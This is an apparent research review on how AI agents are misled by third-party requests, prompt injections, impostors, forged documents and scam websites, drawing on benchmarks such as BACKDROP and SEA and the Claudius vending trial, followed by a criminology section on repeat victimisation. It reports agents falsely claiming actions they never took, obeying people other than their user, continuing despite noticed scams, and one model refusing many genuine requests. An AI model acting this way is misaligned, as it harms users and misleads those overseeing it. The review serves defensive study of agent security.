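Other features of the page made a larger difference than the choice of appeal. When Korgul and colleagues put the same 35 texts in their copy of Gmail, once with a button and once with a link, GPT-OSS-120B clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links, and Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% and 9%. Small edits that made a text refer to the user's task raised the average success rate on one calendar task from 3.3% to 18.6%. In that small test, as with Wu and colleagues' registration form, agents were easier to mislead when the harmful step seemed to be part of their task.

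### Requests from people the user knows

The agents in these wording and persuasion tests ran models that developers have since replaced. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models, including several of the strongest from late 2026, on a benchmark called BACKDROP. The benchmark builds on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps such as email, text messages, shopping and payments. It contains 3,678 versions of 618 AppWorld tasks, with up to six versions per task. One version was clean, others each contained a single hazard, and the last contained every hazard that fitted the task.

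The authority hazard is a request from someone other than the user to change the task. The injection hazard is text in a record that asks for an action outside the task. The other two hazards are a request that requires an app the task doesn't need, and an error that leaves it unclear whether a payment or other change went through.

The "authority" hazard tests whether an agent lets a third party change the user's instructions. The name is misleading, because the sender is a real contact of the user who writes under their own name, is never an official, and usually claims no rank. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has chosen, and an acquaintance emails to suggest a different password. The acquaintance doesn't lie about who they are, so this is not an authority pretext.

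All versions of a task have the same instruction and the same correct outcome. Lia and Roy Dipta can therefore measure the damage a hazard does as

cost = 1 − (pass rate with the hazard ÷ pass rate in the clean version).

Across the 16 models, third-party requests reduced the number of tasks that agents completed by 42.2%, and injections reduced it by 9.7%. Requests caused a larger reduction than injections in every model. Claude Opus 5, for example, completed 92.4% of the clean tasks and 35.4% of those with a third-party request, a relative drop of about 62%.

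This measure combines how often the agent reads the planted text with how often it obeys after reading it. Lia and Roy Dipta report these two rates separately for the versions with all the hazards present. The table gives their results for the five models with the highest clean scores and averages for the rest.

| Model | Read the third-party request | Obeyed it, if read | Read the injection | Obeyed it, if read |
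|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 20% | 69% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96% | 37% | 71% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 44% | 70% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 55% | 75% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 57% | 64% | 17% |
| Six middle models (average) | 80% | 49% | 56% | 25% |
| Five weakest models (average) | 56% | 47% | 43% | 25% |

The five strongest models obeyed 8% of the injections they read, against about 25% for the other eleven. They were hardly better at ignoring third-party requests, which they obeyed 43% of the time, against 47% to 49% for the other two groups. GPT-6 Astra was the main exception, with a rate of 20%. The top five also read more of the user's messages, so they encountered more third-party requests and failed more tasks as a result.

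In about 7% of the runs in which an agent never read the third party's message, the end result still matched what the third party had asked for, or broke the user's instruction in the same way. Some of the apparent obedience therefore had another cause, but the share is too small to change the overall finding.

Lia and Roy Dipta also grouped the results by sender. Agents acted on 47.8% of requests from friends, 43.6% from other contacts, 43.5% from coworkers or managers, 40.3% from family or household members and 39.3% from roommates. The rate for coworkers or managers was about four percentage points below the rate for friends and about four above the rate for roommates, which suggests that agents didn't give special weight to rank.

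This counts against the idea that rank drives the agents' compliance, but the comparison was not controlled. Coworkers and managers share a category of 21 scenarios, so the result for managers alone is unknown. The groups also made different requests. A stricter test would send the same request each time and change only the sender. Rank might also matter less in someone's personal shopping or payments, where a manager has little official standing, than in a company's accounts.

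### Why agents obeyed friends more than injections

BACKDROP's two conditions differ in both the sender and the type of request. The third party's request changes a detail of the user's task, while the injection's adds a separate task. An agent that is already changing a password, for example, only has to type a different password to comply with the third party. The large gap between the conditions therefore doesn't measure how much the sender's identity matters.

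Where the text appeared explains some of the gap between injections and third-party requests. Agents completed 3.6% fewer tasks when injections arrived in emails and 24.3% fewer when they arrived in text messages. Third-party requests reduced completed tasks by about 46% in both, nearly twice the reduction from injections in text messages.

The instructions to the agents may also have encouraged compliance. In 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks, the user ended the request by telling the agent to read the user's messages first. An agent could take this as a hint that the messages contain something relevant, just as asking it to follow a project's README gives that file some authority. Lia and Roy Dipta count obedience as a failure because the agent's standing instructions were to do only what the user explicitly asked. That rule is clear, but a human assistant might have misjudged some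 of these cases too.

The same standing instructions told the agent never to ask anyone for confirmation. This ruled out checking with the user, the most sensible response to a friend's suggestion. The agent could still complete the user's original task, or stop and explain the problem. When a third-party request was the only hazard and the agent read it, agents acted on it and reported success in 53% of runs, completed the original task in 30%, and stopped with an explanation in under 2%. Agents that are free to ask questions might do better.

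The agents were no more careful when more was at stake. They did what the third party wanted in 44.8% of runs when the request involved money or passwords and in 45.9% when it involved something reversible.

### A false claim to be the user

Lia and Roy Dipta also ran a small experiment that compared an authority pretext with other planted texts. They chose ten tasks from *AgentDojo* and placed one of three texts in a record the agent would read, such as the note on a friend's payment. The first text was a request from the contact to change the task, the second was an unsigned injection, and the third was *AgentDojo*'s own message, signed with the user's name. Three models attempted each task four times with each text, which gave 40 runs per model and text.

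| Model | Contact's request | Unsigned injection | Message signed as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The false signature never worked in 120 runs. In the one task that Lia and Roy Dipta show in full, the signed and unsigned messages are fairly closely matched, since both asked for the same small payment to the same account. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the signed message succeeded less often than the unsigned one. The contact's message asked for something different, so its much higher success rate again reflects both the sender and the request.

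This is the clearest null result for an authority pretext on recent models, but its scope is narrow. *AgentDojo*'s message has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train their models to recognise it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a new system may withstand the attacks used in earlier evaluations and still have other weaknesses. The same kind of message, with the correct names filled in, had succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of *AgentDojo*'s full set of cases. The fall to zero shows that newer models can resist a familiar forgery, but leaves open how they would respond to an unfamiliar one.

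A claim to be the user should also be easier to reject than a claim to come from a bank or a finance department, because role labels contradict only the first. The ten-task experiment didn't test the second kind. The main BACKDROP benchmark included some injections that pose as a company, such as a fake email from the payment app Venmo, but Lia and Roy Dipta don't report results for these separately or compare them with versions without the false identity.

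### Are agents especially vulnerable to authority?

For agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the best estimates are that authority cues raise the success rate of injections by 11 to 35 percentage points. The low estimate comes from Wu and colleagues, who deleted official words, and it assumes that their 14.3% is a share of the original rate. The high estimate comes from Rashidi's 20 tasks. Meincke and colleagues found a rise of 10 points in small models without tools. These figures come from different tasks and shouldn't be averaged, but all suggest a real effect that is smaller than the models' general tendency to follow planted text.

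The size of the effect is unknown for the strongest current models. They ignore most ordinary injections, and the three recent models in the ten-task experiment ignored a well-known injection that forges the user's name. Deference to officials can't explain why they so often complied with friends and roommates.

Some older agents, such as Agent-E with GPT-4o, appear especially vulnerable to authority, but recent ones are better described as poor at recognising who may change a task, particularly when the change fits the work already under way. The fraudulent invoice email, for example, requests only a different account number for a payment that the bookkeeper has told the agent to make. The finance department's name might make the fraud more convincing, but BACKDROP suggests that a similar email from an ordinary colleague could also work.

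The email could also report the change of bank as a fact, and models without tools often believe a source described as verified. None of these agent studies compared the same false fact with and without an official source, so they can't show whether authority has more effect on what an agent believes than on whose instructions it follows.

Researchers could test the sender's effect directly by taking BACKDROP's third-party requests, keeping the text and task fixed, and replacing the roommate with a manager, a bank or an unidentified sender. Detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 55% would take about 390 runs of each version, according to the formula Rashidi uses to estimate sample sizes. That is a small number compared with the more than 200,000 runs BACKDROP already includes. The test would still cover only a single message that the agent reads once, whereas a real impostor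 can answer the agent's questions and try again.

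## Do agents check who is asking when an impostor talks to them?

A longer conversation helps the impostor, but it also gives the agent time to check the impostor's claims, for instance by calling the person the impostor claims to be. In a benchmark built to test whether agents make such checks, they rarely did.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use more than 30 simulated apps on behalf of a fictional user. In each task, an impostor played by the language model GPT-5.4 messages the agent to try to get money or sensitive information. The impostor can't change the agent's instructions or what the tools return. The apps share one detailed profile of the user, including family members, bank records and contacts, which the agent can use to check the impostor's claims.

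The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. The team based them on real fraud cases and reviewed them with anti-fraud specialists. The tasks cover eight domains: payments, shopping, social media, work, travel, digital assets, smart-home devices and the agent's own expense account. In one scenario, the impostor poses as the user's mother, reports a medical emergency and asks for small sums, then larger ones. Each scenario comes in four levels of difficulty.

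| Level | What the impostor knows | What happens if the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Relatives and records give true answers |
| 2 | Basic family details | Relatives and records give true answers |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as medical history | Nobody answers, and searches find nothing |
| 4 | Detailed records, such as medical history | Accomplices answer and confirm the story |

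He and colleagues report five measures:

- the money lost and the sensitivity of any information leaked
- the share of checks the agent made, out of those that the impostor's claims called for
- the number of turns before the agent identified the attack and kept refusing
- the attack success rate, which counts any unauthorised payment or leaked credential
- the number of ungrounded action claims, in which the agent says it has done something that it has not done

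### How often the impostor succeeded

The table gives results for all 11 models. In the injection condition, the impostor's messages also gave the agent explicit orders, such as to ignore its safety rules. The last two columns are for plain conversation in Chinese.

| Model | Success rate, Chinese | Chinese with injection | Success rate, English | Checks made | Ungrounded claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
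| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 9.5% | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 195 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 14.2% | 212 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 287 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% | 39.4% | 15.1% | 216 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 15.3% | 187 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 31.6% | 246 |
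| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 6.7% | 191 |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 13.8% | 227 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 9.9% | 120 |

The impostor succeeded against every model, in 16.9% to 84.3% of the Chinese tasks and 38.8% to 94.4% of the English ones, depending on the model. The models' ranking by attack success rate differed between the two languages, and so did the riskiest domains. For example, attacks set at work succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English. He and colleagues conclude that resistance depends on language and culture. But they wrote the two sets of tasks separately, with different characters and apps, so the attacks in the English work tasks may just be harder to resist.

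Every model made fewer than a third of the checks, and the models that checked most were not the safest. DeepSeek-v4 made 31.6% of them and still gave in to three-quarters of the attacks. GPT-5.4 made only 9.5% and gave in to fewer than a fifth, but it was cautious with everyone. It refused 45% of genuine requests from real contacts, even though any check would have confirmed them. Qwen3-8B, Seed 2.0 and GLM-5 carried out every genuine request, but none checked first more than 12.5% of the time.

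Attacks succeeded much more often from level 3 on, where checking stops working. He et al. take this as proof that being able to check is the main defence, but the impostor at level 3 also knows more about the user and makes five to eight requests instead of one to three, so their design can't isolate the effect of checking. Losing the ability to check also makes little difference to agents that rarely use it. Only the step from level 3 to level 4 changes nothing but the checks, and its effect varied by model. Some agents at level 4 called the family, and the accomplice's answer made them more willing to pay.

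*SEA* doesn't test its attacks without the false identity, so it can't separate the identity's effect from those of urgency, emotional pressure and gradually rising sums. The success rates also depend on how well the attacks are designed. Tasks written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set written by a language model.

### Claims to have acted

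An agent makes an ungrounded action claim when it says it has done something it hasn't, such as calling the police. Promises and delaying replies don't count. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in its 160 Chinese conversations, and Gemini 3.1 made 287.

These claims can make a low success rate misleading. A user who reads that the agent has called the police may take no further action, even though the agent never called. The count also includes false reports of payment. If an agent says it has sent the money but hasn't used the payment tool, it may have accepted the whole story, yet the attack counts as a failure because no money moved.

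He and colleagues argue that much of Opus 4.6's apparent safety comes from the agent claiming to act without doing so. Their totals don't establish this, because they include conversations in which the attack succeeded. Testing the argument would require the share of failed attacks in which the agent only claimed to act.

### Adding an injection or a safety prompt

Explicit injection had opposite effects on two of the more resistant models. In Chinese, the attack success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Opus 4.6. The same split appeared in English. He et al. suggest that Opus 4.6 detected the injection and became more guarded, though they did not test this explanation. Testing only one kind of attack would have given the wrong safety ranking of the two models for the other kind.

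Injection often reduced the sums lost even where it raised the success rate. Qwen3-8B's average loss per task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. According to He and colleagues, this happened because agents either paid a small sum quickly or refused outright, which cut short the build-up to larger requests.

They also added safety instructions to the system prompts of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. The table gives the attack success rate before and after.

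| Model and language | Plain conversation | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 18.1% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, English | 43.1% → 16.3% | 72.5% → 70.6% |
| GLM-5, Chinese | 61.8% → 36.9% | 56.2% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5, English | 53.7% → 35.0% | 23.8% → 21.3% |

With the instructions, only one of 160 attacks in plain Chinese conversation succeeded against GPT-5.4. The instructions helped much less against injection, and hardly at all in English. With them, GPT-5.4 also refused 55% of genuine requests, up from 45%.

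The prompt increased both GLM-5's ungrounded claims in Chinese, from 187 to 221, and its rate of checking, from 15.3% to 31.8%. The increase in checking conflicts with He et al.'s claim that the model learned to talk about safety instead of checking.

### Training an agent to check

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to resist impostors, using a method they call META-SEA. GPT-5.4 wrote new attacks, carried them out and revised them based on what had worked. Qwen3-8B learned from the conversations by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a reward. During each conversation, Qwen3-8B gained reward for checking claims and resisting pressure, and lost it for making payments and opening stored credentials. At the end, it received +1 if the attack failed and −0.5 if the attack succeeded.

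The success rate in Chinese fell from 84.3% to 38.8% in plain conversation, and from 86.2% to 51.3% with injection. Checking rose from 9.9% to 24.7%, and ungrounded claims fell from 120 to 37. The trained model completed 87.5% of genuine requests and refused only 5%, so it had not just learned to refuse. In a smaller test, removing the rewards during the conversation and scoring only whole conversations cut the rate of checking from 25.2% to 14.2%.

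GPT-5.4 played the impostor in both training and testing, so the trained model may do worse against other attackers, including people.

### Human impostors

People have fooled working agents with less elaborate stories. In late 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Joanna Stern described the trial in a *Journal* article republished by To Vima. One journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule that didn't exist and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero.

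A second version of Claudius ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and answered to another agent, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash. Claudius turned down requests for lower prices until a reporter, Katherine Long, showed it forged company documents. According to the forged minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the claims on to Seymour, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything became free again.

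The minutes named people in the Slack channel as board members. Claudius could have asked them, but they might have played along, like the accomplices in *SEA*. Asking Anthropic or Andon Labs would have been a better check.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar episode in the company's offices. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. Claudius then announced that a human colleague had been elected as the actual CEO, and the people running the project had to reinstate Seymour, the CEO agent. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful. It also notes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran the same model, which made Seymour a poor safeguard against a false claim that Claudius had believed.

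These episodes show that false documents and false claims can persuade a deployed agent, but they can't show that it complied because of the claimed authority. Someone also talked Claudius into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and it told Stern that the long history of messages may have made the agent lose track of its goals.

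In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own computers. When one researcher posed as an agent's owner, the agent detected the impersonation in the existing chat channel but not in a new one.

An agent that knows who is asking must still work out what that party is allowed to ask for. In one of Boots's experiments, the software authenticated the other agents' genuine identities. In all 60 trials, the recipient, which ran the small model Qwen3-4B, still requested a release that its user had not approved. It did so whether or not the other agent claimed authority, but the rate was already 100% without the claim, so the claim could not have raised it.

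### Recognising a scam and going ahead

An agent may comply even when it is suspicious. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) built 91 fraudulent websites and sent web agents to them with a user's personal details. The agents used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Without privacy guidance, the models sent critical data, such as Social Security numbers, card numbers and passwords, in 54.5% to 93.1% of sessions.

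The average rate fell from 72.7% to 49.4% under the most thorough guidance, which told the agent to pause before submitting anything and ask itself whether the site was safe. Under this guidance, agents that had called the site suspicious still sent critical data in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% for agents that had not.

Some of that suspicion may have come only after the agent had complied. Llama 4 Scout made the remark in the paper's title after sending a Social Security number and card details. If the 35.9% includes other cases like this, it overstates how often agents ignored their own warnings.

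*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 363 scam websites rebuilt mostly from real reports. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who tested deceptive web pages.) The sites deceived the agents in 11% to 35% of tasks, depending on the model. In 220 of the 492 cases of deception (45%), the agent had mentioned a specific risk before it took the harmful step. For example, one agent questioned a rental deposit to a private individual, then paid it.

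The agents usually knew enough to recognise a scam. When Wu, Liu and colleagues asked them directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. But the question is a hint, so this doesn't prove that they had recognised the danger while working.

About nine in ten of the deceived agents that expressed concern cited the user's request as their reason for continuing. Agents that stopped often cited the request too, but argued that it did not cover the website's terms. These stated reasons may not be the real causes of the agents' behavior. An agent told to pay a supplier could likewise treat that instruction as permission to use a new account number or as a reason to ask first.

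Sites that impersonated a brand or an authority deceived agents in 10% to 23% of cases, depending on the model, which was less often than the average scam. This is evidence against agents being especially vulnerable to official identities, but the comparison is uncontrolled. Different kinds of scam probably made different mixes of requests, and agents were far more likely to make payments than to give up passwords or card details.

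In the three models that received it, a one-sentence warning from the user that some sites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points and the task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only 1 point.

Agents can also notice a danger and go ahead anyway when nobody is lying to them. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks in which two harmless facts on different screens add up to a danger, such as a hot-tub booking for a pregnant client. In most of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model, the agent wrote out the conflict in its reasoning before confirming the booking or other action. A warning stopped agents far more often when it came in the user's instruction than when they read the same sentence on a screen.

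Some models largely avoid this gap. Proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of the five configurations that Zhou and colleagues tested did so partly by doing less, leaving at least a third of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished. But GPT-6.1-sol, set to low reasoning effort, completed 83.6% of them.

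## What is repeat victimisation, and how do criminologists explain it?

In the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending-machine trial, staff twice talked the agent Claudius into giving its stock away. The first success may have made the second easier, or Claudius may have been easy to fool all along. Criminologists have studied the same question since the 1970s, when they noticed that a small number of people and places suffer a large share of crime.

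Repeat victimisation occurs when the "same person or place suffers from more than one incident" within a set period. *Repeat Victimisation* (Pease, 1998), a review for British police officers, cites this definition, used by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

### How few victims suffer how much crime

The British Crime Survey records the crimes that a large sample of people in England and Wales suffered over roughly a year, including those they never reported to the police. *Once Bitten, Twice Bitten* (Farrell and Pease, 1993) tabulates the 1992 survey's results, which average about 1.09 crimes per person.

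Some people would suffer several crimes through bad luck even if everyone ran the same risk. The Poisson distribution gives the share of people who would then suffer exactly *k* crimes, where *m* is the average per person:

P(*k*) = *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*!

The last column of the table applies this formula with *m* = 1.09.

| Crimes suffered | Share of people | Share of all crimes | Share of people if only luck mattered |
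|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 0% | 34% |
| 1 | 20.3% | 18.7% | 37% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 12.4% | 7% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 8.8% | 2% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 43.5% | 0.5% |

About 4% of people suffered more than 40% of the crimes, while chance alone would have put only 0.5% of people in that group. But half of the victims suffered only one crime. Lauritsen similarly notes in *Violent Repeat Victimization* that most victims of violent crime don't suffer another within six months or a year.

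Pease averaged four rounds of the survey, counting property crime and personal crime separately. On these figures, 2% of people suffered 41% of property crime (excluding vehicle crime), and 1% suffered 59% of personal crime, which is mostly violence. He warns against putting much weight on the exact numbers, because they depend on counting rules. For example, counting the two kinds separately makes crime look more concentrated, since the people who suffer the most theft are not always those who suffer the most violence.

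Police records understate repeat victimisation. If each burglary independently has a 70% chance of being recorded, both burglaries of a twice-burgled home will be recorded only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The figures above are also decades old, but *Whatever happened to repeat victimisation?* (Pease, Batty and Ignatans, 2018) reports that repeat victims account for a growing share of crime.

### When repeats happen

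Farrell and Pease found that in every study they reviewed, the risk of repeat victimisation was highest immediately after an offence and then fell. In Saskatoon, Canada, a repeat burglary was over twelve times as likely as expected within a month, but less than twice as likely at six months. Half of the repeats within the first month came in the first seven days.

Some of this clustering in time would happen by chance. At 33 schools on Merseyside, 263 of the 296 crimes recorded in 1990 followed an earlier crime at the same school, and 208 of those (79%) came within a month of the previous one. But the schools averaged nine crimes each that year, so about half of the gaps would have been shorter than a month even if every school had faced the same constant risk.

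### The flag and boost explanations

The flag explanation, also called risk heterogeneity, attributes repeat victimisation to lasting differences in risk between targets. In Pease's example, an attractive house without visible security on the edge of a poor area will tempt one burglar after another. If house *i* has a fixed chance *pᵢ* of being burgled each month, a burglary last month does not change this month's chance.

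Under the boost explanation, also called event dependence, a burglary raises the chance of a later burglary at the same house above what it would have been without the first. This compares the house with itself, whereas a repeat rate compares burgled houses with other houses.

A first burglary can raise the risk of another by changing the target, for example if the owner patches a broken window with cardboard. It can also teach the burglar the layout of the house or leave him with a set of keys. Similarly, a first attack on an AI agent may change the agent, but the attacker may also learn which message works without the agent changing at all. Comparing a compromised agent with an uncompromised copy would detect only a change in the agent, because what the attacker has learned applies equally to both.

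Pease uses the example of a sports team that loses its first two matches to show why the difference matters. If the team was weak all along, the coaches need new players, but if the first defeat destroyed its confidence, they should try to rebuild it.

### A high repeat rate without any boost

Suppose 1,000 agents each face two attacks. A weak group of 100 give in to half of the attacks they face, and the other 900 give in to 2%. No agent learns, remembers or changes anything between the attacks. The table shows the expected number of successes.

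| | Weak agents | Strong agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| First attack succeeds | 50 | 18 | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) |
| Second succeeds after the first succeeded | 25 | 0.36 | 25.36 of 68 (37.3%) |
| Second succeeds after the first failed | 25 | 17.64 | 42.64 of 932 (4.6%) |

The second attack is about eight times as likely to succeed against an agent that gave in to the first as against one that resisted. This difference comes entirely from the mix of agents in each group, not from a boost. Weak agents make up 50 of the 68 that gave in to the first attack (74%), but only 50 of the 932 that resisted it (5%).

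The same fixed risks can also make it look as if each compromise weakens an agent further. Nearly all the agents that were compromised twice are weak ones, so a third attack on them succeeds 49% of the time, up from 37% for the second. Farrell and Pease report a similar rise for domestic violence on Merseyside. After a first incident, 35% of households had a second within five weeks, and after a second, 45% had a third. The rise could be due to escalating violence, or to the most violent households making up more of the group at each step.

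Fixed risks can even produce a decline in repeat risk over time. If the 68 agents that gave in to the first attack are attacked until each gives in again, the success rate among those still holding out is 37% on the next attack, then 30%, 22% and 15%. Each agent's risk stays the same, but the weaker agents give in early and leave the group, so the remaining agents are increasingly the stronger ones.

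### Telling the two explanations apart

In 1993, Farrell and Pease largely dismissed the flag explanation for repeat burglary. They argued that the features that make a house vulnerable change too slowly to explain why the risk falls so quickly. The agents above show the flaw in this argument, and by 1998 Pease accepted that either explanation could produce quick repeats. It remained unclear whether fixed differences could produce a decline as steep as the real one.

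Johnson's *Repeat burglary victimisation* (2008) tested this by simulating burglaries in a population of homes built from the 590,856 residential addresses on Merseyside, then comparing them with the 50,691 burglaries that police had recorded there over four years. In some versions the homes differed only in their fixed risk, while in others a burglary also raised a home's later risk. Fixed differences alone could produce concentrations of crime much like the real ones, but reproducing the timing of repeats also required burglaries to raise later risk.

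Johnson measured the fit by adding up the squared differences between the simulated and real figures, so a lower score means a closer fit. Every version with a boost scored 29,223 or lower, while the best version without one scored 54,549. The version with the best score, 6,725, combined a boost that faded over time with differences between areas.

The result depends on how much the simulated homes differed. Johnson based each home's fixed risk on its area, security features and type of housing, and real homes may differ in other ways. But fixed risks alone could produce a decline as steep as Saskatoon's only if burglars hit some homes every few weeks all year round.

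In the Saskatoon data, risk also rose slightly about four months after the first burglary. If homes differed only in fixed levels of risk, the rate of repeat burglary could only fall over time, so a real rise would be evidence against a pure flag explanation. Farrell and Pease suggest that burglars may have waited for insurers to replace the stolen goods, though they also mention that some householders may have falsely reported a second burglary.

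Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization. 'Boosts' or 'Flags'?*, instead applied a statistical model to three rounds of interviews from the 1994 US National Crime Victimization Survey. The model estimated how many personal crimes each respondent would suffer, given their personal characteristics, household and lifestyle. Differences in these factors explained part of the repetition. Members of the same household also tended to suffer similar numbers of crimes, which suggested further differences that the survey had not measured.

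After Tseloni and Pease allowed for both, earlier victimisation still helped to predict later victimisation, and they attribute this remaining link to a boost. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because a difference between people that the survey missed and their relatives don't share could appear in the model as a boost.

Burglars' accounts provide more direct evidence. Pease describes a study of 186 people convicted of burglary, 57 of whom admitted burgling the same target more than once. Some went back because they knew the layout, had kept the keys or expected to find replacement goods. Those reasons depend on the first burglary, so they support the boost explanation. Others returned because the house was an easy target, which fits the flag explanation equally well.

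Police data suggest that burglars often return to the same house. When police solved more than one burglary in a repeat series, the same person was responsible in about 80% of cases. This may overstate the true share, because police can more easily solve two burglaries by one person than two by unrelated people. A return visit also doesn't prove a boost, in which the first burglary makes the second more likely, since a burglar may choose the house both times because it is an easy target.

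Many criminologists accept both explanations because they are compatible and account for different parts of the pattern. Lasting differences explain much of why crime concentrates on certain targets, and a boost helps to explain why repeats come so soon. Researchers can't settle the question with an experiment, because they can't randomly assign houses to be burgled.

### Near repeats and virtual repeats

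A burglary also raises the risk to neighbouring homes for a while. *Exploring Theories of Victimization Using a Mathematical Model of Burglary*, a 2011 journal article, calls a later burglary of one of these homes a near repeat. The extra risk could come from a burglar who has just learned his way around the street, which would explain why it is temporary. Lasting weaknesses that neighbouring homes often share, such as an unlit back alley, can't explain this. Johnson, Bowers and colleagues (2007) note that researchers have explored whether repeat burglaries of the same home are a special case of this wider clustering in space and time.

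A virtual repeat is an offence against a different target that shares the relevant features of the first. Pease gives the example of a burglar who noticed that one company's new petrol stations all had the same floor plan, so learning one taught him how to burgle the rest, even if they were far apart.

Virtual repeats are the more obvious comparison for AI agents, because a message that fools one company's agent may also fool an agent running the same model at a company on another continent. The closest equivalent of a neighbour is probably an agent connected to the first, such as one with access to the same mailbox.

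### Repeated attacks on websites

The same patterns may not hold online, where an attacker can reach thousands of targets without travelling. *Repeat victimization by website defacement* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examined 9.1 million cases from 2010 to 2017 in which hackers broke into websites and changed their contents. The records came from Zone-H, an archive where hackers register their own attacks under nicknames.

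Only 5.6% of the attacks hit a site that was already in the data. The most active 1% of the 17,026 hackers who carried out these repeat attacks were responsible for 57.8% of them. But the same hacker had defaced the same site before in only 6.2% of the repeats, whereas Pease's evidence suggests that returning offenders commit most repeat burglaries.

This seems to fit the flag explanation better than the boost explanation, because different hackers appear to have found the same weak sites. About three-quarters of the attacks were mass defacements, which hit many sites in a short time, often by exploiting a weakness in their servers.

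The archive, however, is poorly suited to detecting a boost. Its administrators normally refuse to register a second attack on a site within a year, because listing a site shows other hackers that it is vulnerable. This rule excludes the period in which burglars most often return, and probably many attacks by returning hackers. Moneva and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the risk peaks early, although they cite a 2004 study of attacks on computer networks in which repeats were most likely within a week.

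### What counts as the same agent?

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should study AI agents as participants in society and not only as tools. He bases this on their ability to interact, act autonomously and adapt, and does not claim that they are conscious. He focuses mainly on agents as offenders, such as pricing programs that learn to collude. He also warns that theories of how people learn crime from one another may not apply to machines, which learn differently and lack feelings such as guilt.

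Repeat victimisation should be easier to apply to agents than those theories, because it requires no assumptions about the target's mind. Burglaries cluster on particular houses, and houses have no minds. But a house is the same house in the same place at each burglary, while an agent may start each session as a fresh copy. Whether a second compromise of an agent counts as a repeat therefore depends on what the two attacks have in common.

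| What counts as the same agent | What lasts from one attack to the next | Can an attack change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Weights, which many other agents share | Not ordinarily |
| The deployment | One organisation's setup: its choice of model, instructions, tools and accounts | Only if the agent can edit its own setup |
| The session | The conversation so far | Yes, until the session ends |
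| The stored state | Memory files, settings and scheduled tasks | Yes, and the change can outlast the session |

Suppose attackers fool a company's agent once in each of ten sessions. Counting by session gives no repeats, and counting by deployment gives nine. If attackers had already fooled another company's agent that ran the same model, all ten would count as repeats when counting by model. Pease calls such a case a virtual repeat.

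Pease argues that the definition of repeat victimisation should depend on its purpose, and that for prevention it should identify something small enough to protect. In a car park, the police should protect a particular car if thieves break into it wherever its owner leaves it, but watch a particular bay if thieves break into whichever car is parked there. Researchers could separate an agent's parts in the same way, by giving its memory files to a fresh copy or by changing its model and leaving everything else in place.

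For most purposes, the deployment is the closest match to a house because it lasts, an attacker can find it again, and its owner can make it more secure. Testing for a boost within the agent also requires a record of the session and the stored state. If an agent starts a new session with the same setup and no stored state, nothing in it can have changed since the last attack, so a repeat must come from a lasting weakness, a better-informed attacker or chance.

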